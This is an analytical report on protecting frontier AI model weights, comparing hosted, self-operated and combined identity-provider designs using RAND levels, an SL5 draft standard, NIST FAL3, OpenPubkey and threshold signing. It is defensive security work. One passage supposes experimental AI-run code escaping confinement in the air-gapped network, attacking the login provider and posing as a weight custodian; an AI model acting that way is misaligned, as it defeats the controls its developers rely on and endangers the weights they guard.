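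An identity provider is a shared service that a developer cannot remove, but the developer can give the enclave a separate one. Reducing standing privileges extends the idea behind AccessManager's expiring grants and is vulnerable to forged logins in the same way.

OpenAI did not mention Entra ID or AccessManager in either announcement, so outsiders cannot tell whether it still uses its 2024 login design for its weights. Later that month, the company said it was "further controlling access to model weights" but did not explain how.

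### RAND's five security levels

The research organisation RAND (2024) proposed a scale for comparing such designs after interviewing 32 experts from AI companies, the security industry and government. Each security level (SL) describes the attackers a system should be able to stop and includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures for logins and suppliers |
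|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Single sign-on, a second login factor and commercial identity tools |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Hardware keys for sensitive actions; reviews of suppliers' security |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Approval by several people; suppliers about as secure as the developer; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Critical protections in hardware; strict lists of approved software; four independent layers |
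| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; software only from the developer or an extremely reliable source; eight independent layers |

In 2024, OpenAI used several approvers, which matches a measure that RAND introduces at SL3. But a single supplier could have undermined both the login and the approvals, so they were probably not independent layers in RAND's sense.

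RAND's advice on suppliers changes as the attackers become stronger. At SL1 it recommends existing products, because an organisation that writes its own security software at that level of investment is more likely to introduce flaws than to remove them. At SL5 it accepts outside software only from an extremely reliable source, but does not say whether a company such as Red Hat would qualify. If a developer wrote its own replacement for Keycloak, the software would have no published flaws at first, partly because nobody outside would be looking for them.

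RAND's SL5 also prohibits alternative ways to recover the keys that protect the weights. An emergency account that could not unlock the weights would still comply.

The higher levels are much less certain than the lower ones. RAND's experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2. On SL4 and SL5, some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to a number of people in the low tens, which others considered unnecessary or impractical. A group that small would make it easier for security staff to question every unexpected login.

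RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the approach beyond weights by proposing five levels for protecting research methods. A person can pass on a research method in a short conversation, which no login system can prevent, so an enclave for weights protects only part of what a competitor might want to steal.

### Other developers' commitments

Google DeepMind has published a security commitment that can be mapped to RAND's scale. Nevo noted in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that DeepMind planned only SL2 protection for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. SL2 is not meant to stop criminal syndicates or insiders, let alone intelligence services. A target level also does not specify how staff log in or who runs the identity provider.

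Nevo, who led RAND's study of model weights, also criticised OpenAI for committing to no concrete security measures even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. OpenAI had described concrete measures in a post a year earlier, but it did not commit to keeping any of them, including AccessManager.

Nevo blamed competition for the weak commitments. A company that spends heavily on security may fall behind rivals that do not, and it would bear only part of the damage if someone stole its models.

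### The SL5 draft standard

A task force at the Institute for Security and Technology, a US non-profit, is trying to turn RAND's highest security level, SL5, into detailed requirements. According to the institute's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, current best practice at frontier AI companies does not reach SL5. The task force wants AI companies to have the option of reaching it by 2028 or 2029.

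Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published the first draft of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. They thank security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, for their contributions, but say this does not imply endorsement. Their list of contributors, which they describe as unfinished, includes nobody from Meta.

The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 skilled people, several years and up to $1 billion. The developer must keep its most sensitive work on an air-gapped network, one with no connection to any outside network. The network can span several sites joined by encrypted links. It contains the weight enclaves, each in a single facility. Only tested and signed software may run in the enclaves, and researchers may not write and run code interactively there.

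Hardware also has to limit how fast data can leave an enclave, though the draft lets the developer choose the limit. If the weights take up two terabytes and the enclave can send out one megabit per second, copying them would take 185 days, even if the attacker could use the whole connection. An attacker who broke the login system and forged an administrator login could not speed this up, as long as no administrator could change the limit through software. The attacker could still damage the model or misuse it inside the enclave.

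The draft's requirements for authentication, administration and suppliers are uneven:

| Subject | Main requirements |
|---|---|
| Authentication | AI chips prove their identity to one another with keys built into the hardware; people use more than one factor at the doors of secure areas |
| Administration | Two authorised people for critical operations on weights or their keys, including at least one weight custodian with the highest clearance |
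| Suppliers | A list of suppliers ranked by importance, continuous assessment, and security rules that also bind subcontractors |

The only control in the draft's chapter on identification and authentication concerns AI chips. A chip has to prove that it is genuine and runs approved software before another chip sends it data, and neither chip relies on its host computer. This protects the weights from a compromised machine, but it does not establish which person submitted a job.

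The rule on administration is more relevant to the weakness in OpenAI's 2024 design. Thiergart and colleagues allow it to be enforced either by splitting a secret between two people, so that neither can act alone, or by using an approval system that needs both of them. An attacker who can forge logins can defeat the approval system if both people log in through the same identity provider, but cannot forge a secret that the provider never held. The draft accepts either method, although only splitting the secret necessarily protects against a compromised provider.

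The supplier rules would have addressed some of Okta's problems in 2022. They cover subcontractors and their suppliers, so they would have applied to Sitel. For critical components with unacceptable supplier risk, the developer should consider making its own version and should keep the source code, build instructions and tests needed to maintain it. A developer could do this with Keycloak, whose code is public, but not with Entra ID. However, much of the supplier guidance is about hardware, and the draft does not name identity software as a critical component.

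The SL5 draft standard requires two suppliers only for encryption between sites. Each link must pass through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. The draft has no similar rule for identity providers, although a compromised identity provider could do just as much harm as a compromised encryption device.

### Who would run the provider under SL5

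The SL5 draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues does not specify who should run the identity provider, partly because the draft is incomplete. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as special buildings and new chips. The full standard will build on Impact Level 6, the US Defense Department's rules for cloud systems that hold secret data, and those rules include ordinary requirements for staff logins.

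The air gap nevertheless rules out the usual hosted service, because the enclave could not connect to it. A vendor could instead install a separate copy of its service inside the developer's network. Cloud companies already run isolated services for governments, so this is a realistic option for a large customer.

Running such a copy would in practice be close to self-operation with a support contract. The vendor's staff could not administer it over the internet, as they can an ordinary tenant. To work on it in person, they would need the highest clearance or a continuous escort from someone who had it, and the developer would log what they did. The vendor would still write the software, but the developer would control access to the signing key.

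Updates would still have to come from outside. The draft requires the developer to hold all external data in a separate staging area and screen it before transfer. This would delay every patch, so an emergency route for urgent fixes would matter even more.

The developer would also have to decide where to put the provider. Enclaves at different sites may not have a direct network connection, so a provider inside one enclave could not directly serve the others. A provider in the wider air-gapped network might be able to serve them all through their controlled boundaries. But AI models also run experimental code in that network that has not passed full human review. A program that escaped its confinement there could attack the provider and then pose as a weight custodian. Giving each enclave its own provider would avoid that risk, but the developer would then have to guard several signing keys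 and keep several directories up to date.

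## Designs in which one identity provider cannot admit anyone alone

An ordinary identity provider can admit anyone by itself, whether a vendor or the developer runs it. Requiring extra approvers, as OpenAI's AccessManager does, does not help if they log in through the same provider. Three designs remove this single point of failure. At the strictest level in NIST's guidelines, the relying party checks a hardware key itself. OpenPubkey adds a separate service that authenticates the user again, and threshold signing splits the signing key among several servers.

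### A hardware key that the console checks itself

NIST's 2025 guidelines on federated login, SP 800-63C-4, define three federation assurance levels (FALs). At FAL1 and FAL2 the relying party needs only a valid login token. At FAL3 the user also has to prove to the relying party that they hold a particular authenticator, such as a hardware security key. NIST includes this requirement to protect against a compromised identity provider.

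A FAL3 login to the enclave's job console could work like this:

1. The researcher logs in at the provider, and the browser brings a login token to the console.
2. The console checks the token in the usual way.
3. The console looks up the public key it has on file for the researcher and sends the browser a random challenge.
4. The researcher touches the hardware key, which signs the challenge.
5. The console verifies that signature and opens a session only if both checks succeed.

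Someone with the provider's stolen signing key can pass step 2 but not step 4. The attempt also gives the developer its own evidence of possible impersonation, because a valid token followed by a failed key check means that either the researcher has a problem with their own key or someone else is using the researcher's name.

Researchers can use the same hardware key for both the provider and the console, because many hardware keys create a separate key pair for each site. The public key registered with the provider cannot be used to answer the console's challenge.

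### Who has to register the key

The protection depends on how the console got the public key it looks up in step 3. NIST allows three ways:

| How the console learns the key | What someone who can forge login tokens could do |
|---|---|
| The login token names it | Name their own key, unless the console also requires a certificate that the provider cannot issue |
| The user registers it at first login | Register their own key for a researcher who has none on file |
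| The console's administrator issues it | Nothing without the researcher's hardware key |

NIST tells relying parties to trust a key named in a token only as much as the rest of the token. A smart card can still work well in these designs if someone other than the identity provider issues the card's certificate and the console checks whose name is on the certificate.

When users register their own keys, the console first admits them on the token alone, for at most five minutes and only to register the key. If they already have a key on file, they must use it before adding another. The risk returns when a researcher loses their only key. NIST forbids the console from asking for the key being removed, because the user may no longer have it. If users can remove keys online, a forger might report a researcher's key as lost and then register a new one.

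An enclave should therefore have its own administrators issue the keys. In NIST's example, the administrator keeps a stock of keys, each already assigned to one account. The researcher comes in person and logs in through the provider at a workstation the administrator controls. The administrator then hands over the key, and the researcher uses it there for the first time. NIST also requires the administrator to confirm the researcher's identity independently. At an enclave, this could mean checking a passport against hiring records, because an attacker may have altered the provider's directory.

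The companion volume on authenticators has a weaker rule. Sakimura (2025), in *On NIST SP800-63-4 and the Binding Level of Assurance and account hijack possibilities*, objected that this rule lets users add a strong authenticator during a session they opened with a weak one. An attacker with only a stolen password could then register their own hardware key. An enclave can avoid this by registering keys only in person.

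The console also needs its own list of who may use the weights. If it reads group membership from the token instead, a compromised provider could promote an accomplice who already has a key for less sensitive work. For the same reason, the console should not automatically create accounts for new names in valid tokens.

FAL3 uses equipment that developers can already buy, and NIST's examples include smart cards and ordinary hardware keys. Most of the extra work is changing each relying party's software and staffing a desk to issue replacements. A developer can limit that work by requiring FAL3 only for sensitive actions, which NIST allows.

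### OpenPubkey: a new key for each login

Keeping a register of hardware keys is easy for one console but harder for hundreds of servers. OpenPubkey, an open-source project that began at the access-control company BastionZero, lets a separate service do the second check for all the servers.

OpenPubkey first ties each login token to a key pair that the researcher's computer creates for the occasion. It uses the nonce, which an OpenID Connect provider must copy from the login request into the token. OpenPubkey calculates it as

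nonce = SHA3(*r*, *pk*, *alg*)

where *r* is a random value, *pk* is the new public key and *alg* is the name of the signature method. SHA3 is a hash function, which turns any input into a short value that nobody can feasibly produce from a different input.

1. The researcher's login program creates the key pair and the random value, then calculates the nonce.
2. It sends the nonce to the provider with the login request.
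3. The provider authenticates the researcher and signs a token that contains the nonce.
4. The program attaches *r*, *pk* and *alg* to the token and signs the result with its private key. OpenPubkey calls this a PK token.
5. The server recalculates the hash, compares it with the nonce in the token and verifies both signatures.

The provider treats the nonce like any other, so the vendor doesn't have to change its service. Nobody can substitute another public key later, because the hash would no longer match. A thief who copies the PK token cannot sign new requests without the private key, which the program deletes when the researcher finishes.

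Key binding alone does not stop a dishonest provider. The provider can create its own key pair, calculate a matching nonce and sign a token that names the researcher. The server expects a new key at every login, so an unfamiliar key does not reveal the forgery. Heilman (2023), who helped design OpenPubkey, acknowledged in *OpenPubkey (Augmenting OpenID Connect with User held Signing Keys)* that a thief with Google's signing key could attach their own public key to someone else's name. OpenPubkey addresses this problem with a cosigner.

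### The cosigner

The cosigner is a second service, which someone other than the provider should run. The login program sends it the PK token after step 4. The cosigner authenticates the researcher again, for instance with a hardware key, and adds its own signature. The server then requires signatures from both services, and an attacker who controls only one of them cannot get the other's signature.

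For this to work, the cosigner needs its own register of hardware keys, which the developer should enroll in person, as it would for FAL3. The cosigner must also confirm that the person it authenticates is the one named in the token. OpenPubkey makes the cosigner optional, so the developer must configure every server to reject tokens that lack the cosigner's signature.

OpenPubkey supports the cosigner only for people who log in through a browser, so a compromised identity provider could still forge a token for a training job's service account. An enclave would have to give its programs credentials from another source, or an attacker who controlled the provider could pose as a program that reads the weights.

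Primbs and Menth identified another weakness. If researchers use the same provider to log in to the canteen's booking site, that site, if malicious, could send the provider a nonce made from its own public key and receive a token linking the researcher's name to that key. OpenPubkey's designers proposed that the recipient accept only tokens obtained by trusted applications. Primbs and Menth, who were proposing a rival scheme, objected that judging which applications to trust is too great a burden for ordinary users. Their objection is fair for email or messaging, but it matters less in an enclave, where administrators can approve one or two login programs and block the rest.

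### OpenPubkey in use

People already use the key-binding part of OpenPubkey to log in to servers. Cloudflare's *Open-sourcing OpenPubkey SSH (OPKSSH)* announced the public release of opkssh, a tool that had belonged to BastionZero. It works with SSH, the standard protocol for controlling a server from a command line. A user logs in through the browser, and opkssh creates an SSH key that contains the PK token. According to its documentation, it supports Google, Microsoft and GitLab as providers, as well as Authelia, which an organisation can run itself.

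The Linux distribution Debian includes opkssh. *Review Request* (Olasagasti Uranga, 2025) proposed it for Fedora, another distribution, in December 2025, and Fedora closed the review the following March. The spread of opkssh is evidence that key binding is practical, but it is little evidence about the cosigner, because opkssh trusts the identity provider alone. OpenPubkey's code includes a cosigner as an example program that runs on the programmer's own computer. A developer would probably have to do much of the work of turning it into a reliable service.

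OpenID Connect itself may soon include key binding. *OpenID Connect Key Binding 1.0* (Hardt and Heilman, 2026) proposed that the provider put the login program's public key in a dedicated field of the token, after the program proves that it has the private key. The draft also requires recipients to accept tokens only from applications on a fixed list, much like the remedy for Primbs and Menth's attack. The OpenID Foundation's *Public Review Period for Proposed Implementer’s Draft of OpenID Connect Key Binding* (2026) scheduled a vote, ending on 7 September 2026, on the first stable draft. The draft would make stolen tokens useless in more products, but a compromised provider could still write an attacker's key into the new field.

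### Splitting the signing key

In threshold signing, several servers each hold a share of the signing key, and a minimum number of them must cooperate to sign a token. In a 2-of-3 system, any two of the three servers can sign a token together.

A small example shows how the shares work. Suppose the key is 7, and all arithmetic is modulo 11, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The setup program chooses a random slope, here 4, and draws the line *f*(*x*) = 7 + 4*x*. Each server gets one point on the line:

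| Server | Share |
|---|---|
| A | *f*(1) = 0 |
| B | *f*(2) = 4 |
| C | *f*(3) = 8 |

Any two points determine the line and therefore the key. With the shares from A and B, the key is 2*f*(1) − *f*(2) = −4, which is 7 modulo 11. One share alone reveals nothing about the key, because every possible key has a line through that point.

Real keys are vastly larger, and the servers never reassemble them. In one family of schemes, the signature on a message *m* is *H*(*m*)^*s*, where *s* is the key and *H* turns the message into a suitable number. Servers A and B each raise *H*(*m*) to the power of their own share, and anyone can combine the results:

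*H*(*m*)^*s* = (*H*(*m*)^*f*(1))² × (*H*(*m*)^*f*(2))⁻¹

The console checks the combined signature with a single public key, as if one server had produced it. Some proposals, such as *Attribute-based Single Sign-On*, distribute the provider's role among servers but still issue tokens in a standardised format.

An attacker who takes over one of the three servers cannot forge a token, and if one server fails, the other two can still log people in. An attacker who controls two servers can forge tokens for anyone. An alternative is to require every server to take part in each login. *A Holistic Approach to Enhanced Security and Privacy in Digital Health Passports* (2021) describes one such system, PESTO, which Baum and colleagues published in 2020. An attacker would need to control all of PESTO's servers at the same time, but one failed server would stop all logins.

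### Each server has to check the user

Tan, Chen and colleagues (2023) pointed out in a conference talk about systems that divide a secret among servers that splitting the key achieves little if the servers sign whatever one of them requests. If the user logs in to one master server and the others trust it, an attacker needs to compromise only the master. Every server therefore has to authenticate the user independently.

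*PASTA* describes a password login protocol in which any *t* of *n* servers jointly check the password and issue a token, so the user logs in only once. Even *t* − 1 compromised servers cannot forge a token or test password guesses offline. The protocol needs two rounds of messages, the minimum possible.

Miao and colleagues found that a PASTA login over the internet took only 1 to 5% longer than a simple single-server login. On a local network, the relative increase was larger for one type of token, but still only a few milliseconds. Researchers in an enclave would not notice the difference. It is harder to run several servers with separate administrators and to adapt a password protocol to the hardware keys that an enclave should use.

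Each server also needs its own trustworthy copy of the directory. If all three read from a single copy, an attacker who adds an account to it will receive properly signed tokens from honest servers. Separate copies avoid this but give intruders more places to steal staff data, a drawback that *A Holistic Approach* also raises for health records. The servers should not all run the same software either, since a flaw like the one in Keycloak's password reset page would affect them all.

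Companies already use key splitting for cryptocurrency wallets, and Tan and colleagues list Fireblocks and Coinbase among them. Threshold systems that issue login tokens are still research proposals, and a developer would have to build much of the service. The developer might also need a patent licence in Europe, where PASTA's four designers are the inventors on Mohassel, Agrawal and colleagues' *Password Based Threshold Token Generation*, a patent published in May 2026.

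### Refused logins, stolen sessions and shared administrators

A developer can add FAL3 or a cosigner to an ordinary hosted provider but cannot split a signing key that Okta or Microsoft holds. Threshold signing would require a vendor willing to run one of the servers.

| Design | What a hosted provider could still do | What the developer would have to run |
|---|---|---|
| FAL3 with keys issued in person | Refuse to issue tokens; see who logs in and when | A key register, a replacement desk and the second check in each relying party |
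| OpenPubkey with a cosigner | Refuse to issue tokens; see who logs in and when; forge tokens for software | The cosigner, its signing key and its register of hardware keys |
| 2-of-3 signing, with one server at the vendor | See the logins it helps to sign; block logins only if another server is down | The other two servers, with a directory for each |

None of these designs protects a session after login. An attacker who steals a session token, as the Okta intruders did in 2023, can skip every check described above. In *Comparative Analysis and Framework Evaluating Web Single Sign-On Systems*, Alaca and van Oorschot (2018) noted that session theft threatened virtually every way of logging in to websites, and described tying tokens to the browser as a defence. Okta has since begun to support this. A console that keeps its own register of hardware keys can also require a new touch of the key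 before any job reads the weights, without contacting the provider. Malware on the researcher's workstation could still wait for a touch and use it to approve a different job.

An attacker who controls the console itself can disable both checks, so the console needs at least as much protection as the provider.

The two checks also have to fail independently. If one administrator can change both the directory and the key register, an attacker who hijacks that person's account can create a user and register a key for it. Less obviously, the checks are also linked if the register's administrators log in through the provider the register is meant to guard against. They need a separate login with its own recovery procedure. The cosigner also should not run on a cloud whose access depends on that provider.

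Using a hosted provider already separates some duties, because the vendor's staff cannot edit the developer's key register. The developer must still divide the remaining duties among its own staff so that the people who manage the tenant cannot issue hardware keys. If it operates the provider itself, it must also deny the people who run the servers access to the register, which is difficult with only a few administrators.

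## The two options compared for an example weight enclave

Suppose a developer keeps its weights in an enclave with 40 users, six administrators and no direct internet access. The probabilities below are also hypothetical. The developer owns the machines, because in a rented cloud the cloud company's identity service would still control the storage. Users work at managed workstations that can reach both the internet and the enclave's login gateway. The SL5 draft standard would not allow such workstations, but the air gap it requires would also rule out an ordinary hosted provider, leaving little to compare.

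In the hosted design, a researcher logs in at Okta or Microsoft, and the browser carries the login token to the enclave's job console. The enclave never contacts the vendor, because a small relay outside it fetches the vendor's public keys and passes them in. In the self-operated design, Keycloak runs inside the enclave with its own directory and a hardware security module for the signing key, and it accepts no accounts from the corporate network. The combined design keeps the hosted login, but after the console accepts the vendor's token, the developer must also touch a hardware key that they registered in person.

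| | Hosted | Self-operated | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can cause a false login | Vendor staff with enough access, an intruder at the vendor, or anyone who controls a tenant administrator's account | An enclave administrator, someone who hijacks one's account, or a software supplier whose malicious release gets in | Only someone who defeats both checks |
| Does the service face the internet? | Yes | No | The hosted login does; the second check does not |
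| Who patches it | Vendor | Developer | Vendor patches the login; developer patches the second check |
| Who would notice an attack | Vendor, for attacks inside its own systems; developer, for odd logins or changes to its tenant | Developer only | Either; a valid token followed by a failed key check alerts the developer |
| What an outage does | Stops new logins until the vendor recovers | Stops new logins until the developer's staff repair the provider | Stops new logins if either check fails |

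The calculations below leave out attacks on the job console and on sessions after login, because all three designs are exposed to them.

Outages make little difference to the choice either. The Federal CIO Council's *Cloud Identity Playbook* (2022), written for US agencies, puts the reliability of hosted identity services at up to 99.99% or better, which allows about 53 minutes of downtime a year. If the developer's own check works 99.9% of the time, it is down for almost nine hours a year, and the combined design is down for at most 9.6 hours. Most training jobs would continue during an outage, so 40 researchers could put up with the downtime.

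### How many mistakes the developer can afford

Suppose that in any year there is a 2% chance that a compromised hosted provider leads to a false login at the enclave. Suppose there is also a 1% chance that the developer's own mistakes do, for example because it left a former employee in an administrator group. If the two are independent, the chance of avoiding both is 0.98 × 0.99, so the yearly risk of the hosted design is

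1 − 0.98 × 0.99 = 2.98%

Suppose that in the self-operated design the risk from software suppliers is 0.5%, and call the risk from the developer's own mistakes *e*. The total risk is 1 − 0.995 × (1 − *e*), which is below the hosted design's 2.98% as long as *e* is below about 2.5%. The developer could therefore be almost two and a half times as likely to make a disastrous mistake as with a hosted provider and still have a lower total risk. Adding the risks gives nearly the same answer because they are small. Self-operation removes 1.5 percentage points of supplier risk, so the total is lower if the developer's own risk rises by less than about 1.5 points.

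The result depends heavily on the figure for the hosted provider:

| Yearly risk from the hosted provider | Total risk of the hosted design | Self-operation is better if own-error risk is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| 2% | 3.0% | 2.5% |
| 5% | 6.0% | 5.5% |

In the top row, the developer would have to run a whole identity provider and make no more disastrous mistakes than it made while managing one tenant. That is unlikely, because it would have many more chances to make them when running the whole provider.

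No public data can settle which row is right. In autumn 2023, intruders took over sessions at five of Okta's more than 13,000 customers, or less than 0.04%. That figure is a poor guide to a frontier AI developer's risk, because attackers choose their victims and because it covers only the takeovers that someone discovered. No comparable figure can be calculated for self-operated providers, since nobody knows how many organisations run one, and an organisation that loses its signing key may never announce it. CISA's *Hybrid Identity Solutions Guidance (HISG)* compares four ways to connect an organisation's own logins to a cloud service, but does not estimate how likely a breach is for any of them.

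The calculation is still useful because it shows what the two sides must disagree about. Someone who prefers the vendor-hosted option must believe either that the risk from the vendor is well below 2% or that operating the provider in-house would add more than 1.5 percentage points of risk from mistakes. A developer can estimate the risk from its own mistakes better than the risk from the vendor, because it can test its own staff.

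### Two checks and a shared cause

Suppose each of the two checks in the combined design has a 3% chance of failing in a given year, roughly the total for the hosted design. If the failures are independent, the chance that both checks fail that year is 0.03 × 0.03, or 0.09%, which makes the hosted design alone about 33 times as risky.

Now suppose there is also a 0.5% chance of an event that defeats both checks at once, such as the hijacking of an administrator who controls both. The risk becomes

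1 − 0.995 × 0.9991 = 0.59%

The shared cause now accounts for about 85% of the total risk. Halving each check's failure rate would reduce the risk only to 0.52%, while halving the risk from the shared cause would reduce it to 0.34%. The developer should therefore separate the two checks before spending money on strengthening either one.

The 0.09% figure may be too high because it counts any year in which both checks fail, even if the developer repairs the first check months before the second fails. It may also be too low, because an attacker who has defeated the first check has a strong reason to work on the second, which makes the two failures less independent than two accidents would be.

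The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, similarly concluded from the Lapsus$ breaches that only several layers of security can ensure that a breach at one provider does not compromise the whole organisation. Okta's *How to Choose an Identity Solution You Can Trust* argues that an identity breach or outage does more harm than a failure of any other system. Okta uses this to persuade customers to choose their provider carefully, but it is at least as good a reason not to depend on a single provider.

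With these numbers, the self-operated design could match 0.59% only if the developer's own-error risk were below 0.1%, which few teams could honestly claim. A self-operated provider could also have a second check, but the developer would need enough people to run the provider and the check separately.

### The case for hosting

CISA advises US federal agencies to move from on-premises logins to a "cloud-primary" approach, in which a hosted service is the main source of identity for most purposes. CISA thinks vendors may be better prepared than agencies to handle attackers who try passwords in bulk, and that hosted services make phishing-resistant logins and detailed logs easier to adopt.

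CISA is addressing organisations that have an old on-premises directory and staff who need business applications in the cloud. The enclave has neither, and its users log in with hardware keys. All its applications are inside, and people on the internet cannot reach a self-operated login page to try passwords. CISA also acknowledges that some agencies need to keep all authentication on their own premises. It tells agencies to consider their limited view of a vendor's infrastructure and the risk they would concentrate in one company.

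Okta and Microsoft, which both sell hosted identity, emphasise their specialist staff. Okta's *Privacy, Security, Efficiency*, which promotes such services, contrasts identity "provisioned by experts" with an overworked employee trying to remember where a private key is. Microsoft (2026) reports in its annual *Digital Defense Report* that it employs the equivalent of 35,000 full-time security engineers. Six administrators cannot match that range of skills.

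However, most of Microsoft's engineers presumably work on other products, and none of them decides which of the 40 users may open the weights. According to the Federal CIO Council, managing identities and access remains the customer's job in every type of cloud service. Zaman and colleagues list many events for Okta's customers to monitor, including new and reactivated users, changes to permissions or second factors, and suppliers entering the customer's tenant. Hosting reduces the number of specialists the developer needs, but the developer still has to manage access and monitor these events.

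Central repair is a stronger argument for the hosted provider, and it became more important in 2026. Microsoft (2026) warns in a summary for security chiefs that the time between the disclosure of a flaw and attacks on it has shrunk to single-digit days. Attackers can also study each patch to find the flaw it fixes, and AI helps them turn that into an attack faster. Keycloak's operators therefore have to patch before attackers reach them after every serious announcement, while customers of a hosted provider usually hear of a flaw only after the provider has repaired it.

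The enclave has some protection in that race because an attacker must reach a flaw to exploit it. In the AI-orchestrated intrusions Microsoft observed, the attackers consistently got in through internet-exposed services running software with known flaws. Only a few dozen managed workstations could reach the enclave's identity provider, which would give the administrators more time to patch it unless an attacker already controlled one of those workstations. Even with a vendor-hosted provider, they would still have to patch the gateway, the job console and the servers.

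A hosted provider can also see attacks on many customers at once. Microsoft processes more than 165 trillion security signals a day, including about 31 million warnings of risky logins and accounts. The Hacker News' *Okta Links ShinyHunters-Associated Vishing Group to New INCEPTION Data Leak Site* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Okta connected an active group of phone scammers to a new website for stolen data, which no single customer could easily have done. Nobody had confirmed who was behind the site.

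The developer can benefit from some of this without being a customer, because vendors publish many of their findings. A vendor that sees many customers may also still miss an intruder, as Cloudflare's experience in 2023 shows. A practitioner quoted in ITPro's *Everything we know so far about Okta's data breach* argued that the breach was discovered only because the attackers had picked customers capable of catching them. The same person complained that too many organisations had outsourced the system on which all their other logins depend and had no way to detect its abuse. A developer that rents a provider can avoid that position, but only by doing much of the monitoring that hosting seemed to make unnecessary.

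### The case for self-operation

Heisler (2024), in *Identity*, makes the most direct argument for self-operation. He is the chief executive of Authentik Security, which sells an identity provider that customers run themselves. He argues that every hosted provider gives attackers more to aim at, because sensitive data crosses the public internet and customers share infrastructure. He also thinks it is easier to lock down a system for one organisation than to protect every possible customer's settings on shared machines.

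The Federal CIO Council, which generally favours hosting and has no product to sell, describes the same difference. A hosted provider's customers share hardware and are separated only by software, while an agency that runs its own provider has dedicated hardware and full control over its settings. That control suits the enclave, whose 40 users need only one or two ways to log in, because the developer could leave most of Keycloak's optional features off.

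With self-operation, the vendor's support staff and contractors can no longer cause a false login, but the people who write the software still can. Microsoft (2026) lists the compromise of open-source software suppliers among the three most significant threats it expects over the next year. Microsoft profits when customers choose its hosted service instead, but the SolarWinds campaign shows that the danger is real. The example's 0.5% for software suppliers may therefore be too low for a developer that installs every release immediately. It is more plausible for one that delays routine releases and blocks outgoing connections.

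A self-operated provider is also not exposed to breaches that begin with another customer. When attackers stole files from Okta's support system in 2023, most affected customers had probably done nothing unusual to attract them. A flaw in widely used software can still expose many operators, as in the 2020 attacks on VMware's identity servers that the NSA reported. However, the attacker has to break into each network separately, and each operator has a chance to block or notice the attempt.

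The third advantage is full logs, which let the developer compare the tokens its provider issued with the logins its console accepted. If 40 researchers log in three times a day, a short program can match the day's 120 pairs of entries in seconds, and a person could then investigate every mismatch. The comparison fails if nobody investigates the mismatches, or if the person who does is the administrator whose account the attacker has hijacked.

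Heisler also claims that modern tools have made self-hosted software easy to install and maintain, in contrast to Microsoft's AD FS, which he calls unwieldy. He is probably right about installation. But an enclave's administrators spend most of their effort keeping intruders out and responding when something goes wrong, and installation tools help little with that.

Microsoft's practice is some of the best evidence for a self-operated identity provider, because it goes against the company's commercial interest. *Enhanced Security Admin Environment* describes a separate, hardened Active Directory for the accounts of an organisation's directory administrators. Microsoft no longer recommends this design to most customers, and warns that its complexity and cost create additional risk, but makes an exception for isolated sites that cannot use cloud services. Microsoft also says it still runs a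 similar system, with its own support staff, because of the "extreme security requirements" of providing cloud services.

The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft's system protects administrators and not ordinary users. But the enclave resembles both exceptions, since it is isolated and has extreme security requirements, although it lacks Microsoft's staff.

### What six administrators can cover

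Google's *Being On-Call* sets a minimum of eight engineers for a single-site team that covers a service day and night, so that two people are always on call and nobody is on call more than a quarter of the time. Six administrators working in pairs would each be on call one week in three, and if one resigned, the other five would be on call 40% of the time. alienchow's blog post on running online services, *Debugging SRE #2*, gives six as the minimum and eight as comfortable, but points out that Google provides no data for its figure. Google derives the figure from its own limit on how much on-call work is reasonable, so six people could do the job if they accepted a heavier load.

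The six administrators could not easily cover on-call duty as two separate teams. Suppose three run the identity provider and three run a second check, so that no one person can defeat both. With one person on call per team, each administrator is on call every third week without a backup, and with two, each is on call two weeks in three. Two full teams by Google's standard would need 16 administrators for 40 users. The combined design avoids much of this problem because the vendor's staff keep the login service running at night, and the developer has to cover only the second check.

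The developer can reduce the burden further by accepting more closures. Google typically expects a response within five minutes for urgent services and 30 minutes for others. The enclave's identity provider doesn't need to be repaired that fast at night, but someone may need to stop an intruder. The company's general security team, which probably already works at night, could have the power to close the login gateway and end sessions, but no other power in the enclave. The administrators would then do most repairs during the day.

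At Keycloak's 2026 pace, the enclave would get around 17 security releases a year. If each takes two administrators two days to test and install, that comes to 68 working days a year, about a third of one person's time. The total amount of work is less of an obstacle than its timing and the expertise it requires. A release may arrive on a Friday evening, and someone who understands the system has to handle it.

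A small enclave may also give its administrators too little practice in handling problems. Google warns that engineers who rarely deal with a live system become overconfident or lose confidence, and discover what they don't know only during an incident. It recommends that each engineer be on call at least once or twice a quarter, and that teams rehearse failures. The enclave's administrators would easily be on call that often, but with 40 users they might go months without a serious problem, so rehearsals would be their only regular practice.

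Isolation also cuts the enclave off from some vendor support. Microsoft recommends a yearly security assessment for organisations that run Active Directory, but customers need a subscription to its cloud to see the results. Its monitoring product for the directory also needs a cloud connection. If the enclave used Active Directory, the developer would have to open a route to these services or do without them. Without them, it would need to do its own monitoring, which takes different skills from running the directory.

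Self-operation is likely to keep its advantage only if the developer can:

- close the enclave within minutes at any hour, and install an urgent fix within two days
- replace the signing key and restore the directory without outside help
- have someone outside the administrators' team investigate every mismatch between tokens issued and logins accepted
- find the weak points in its own configuration, or bring in vetted testers who can
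- continue to do all this if two of the six administrators leave in the same year.

The last condition is the easiest to overlook, because only one person may know much of what keeps a small system secure. If the developer loses that person, its own-error risk can rise from 1% to a much higher level without any change in the software. Before moving the enclave's logins to its own provider, the developer could run the provider for several months on a less important system and measure how long patches, restorations and responses to staged attacks take. If the staff miss the target times during the trial, the developer should not assume they will meet them once the provider protects the weights.

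### A state attacker with one target

The calculations so far treat a compromise as a chance event, but an intelligence service that wants this developer's weights will look for the easiest route and keep trying. Thiergart and colleagues assume that such an attacker has skills years ahead of public knowledge and has spent decades gaining access to systems. It could already have access to a large identity vendor's systems.

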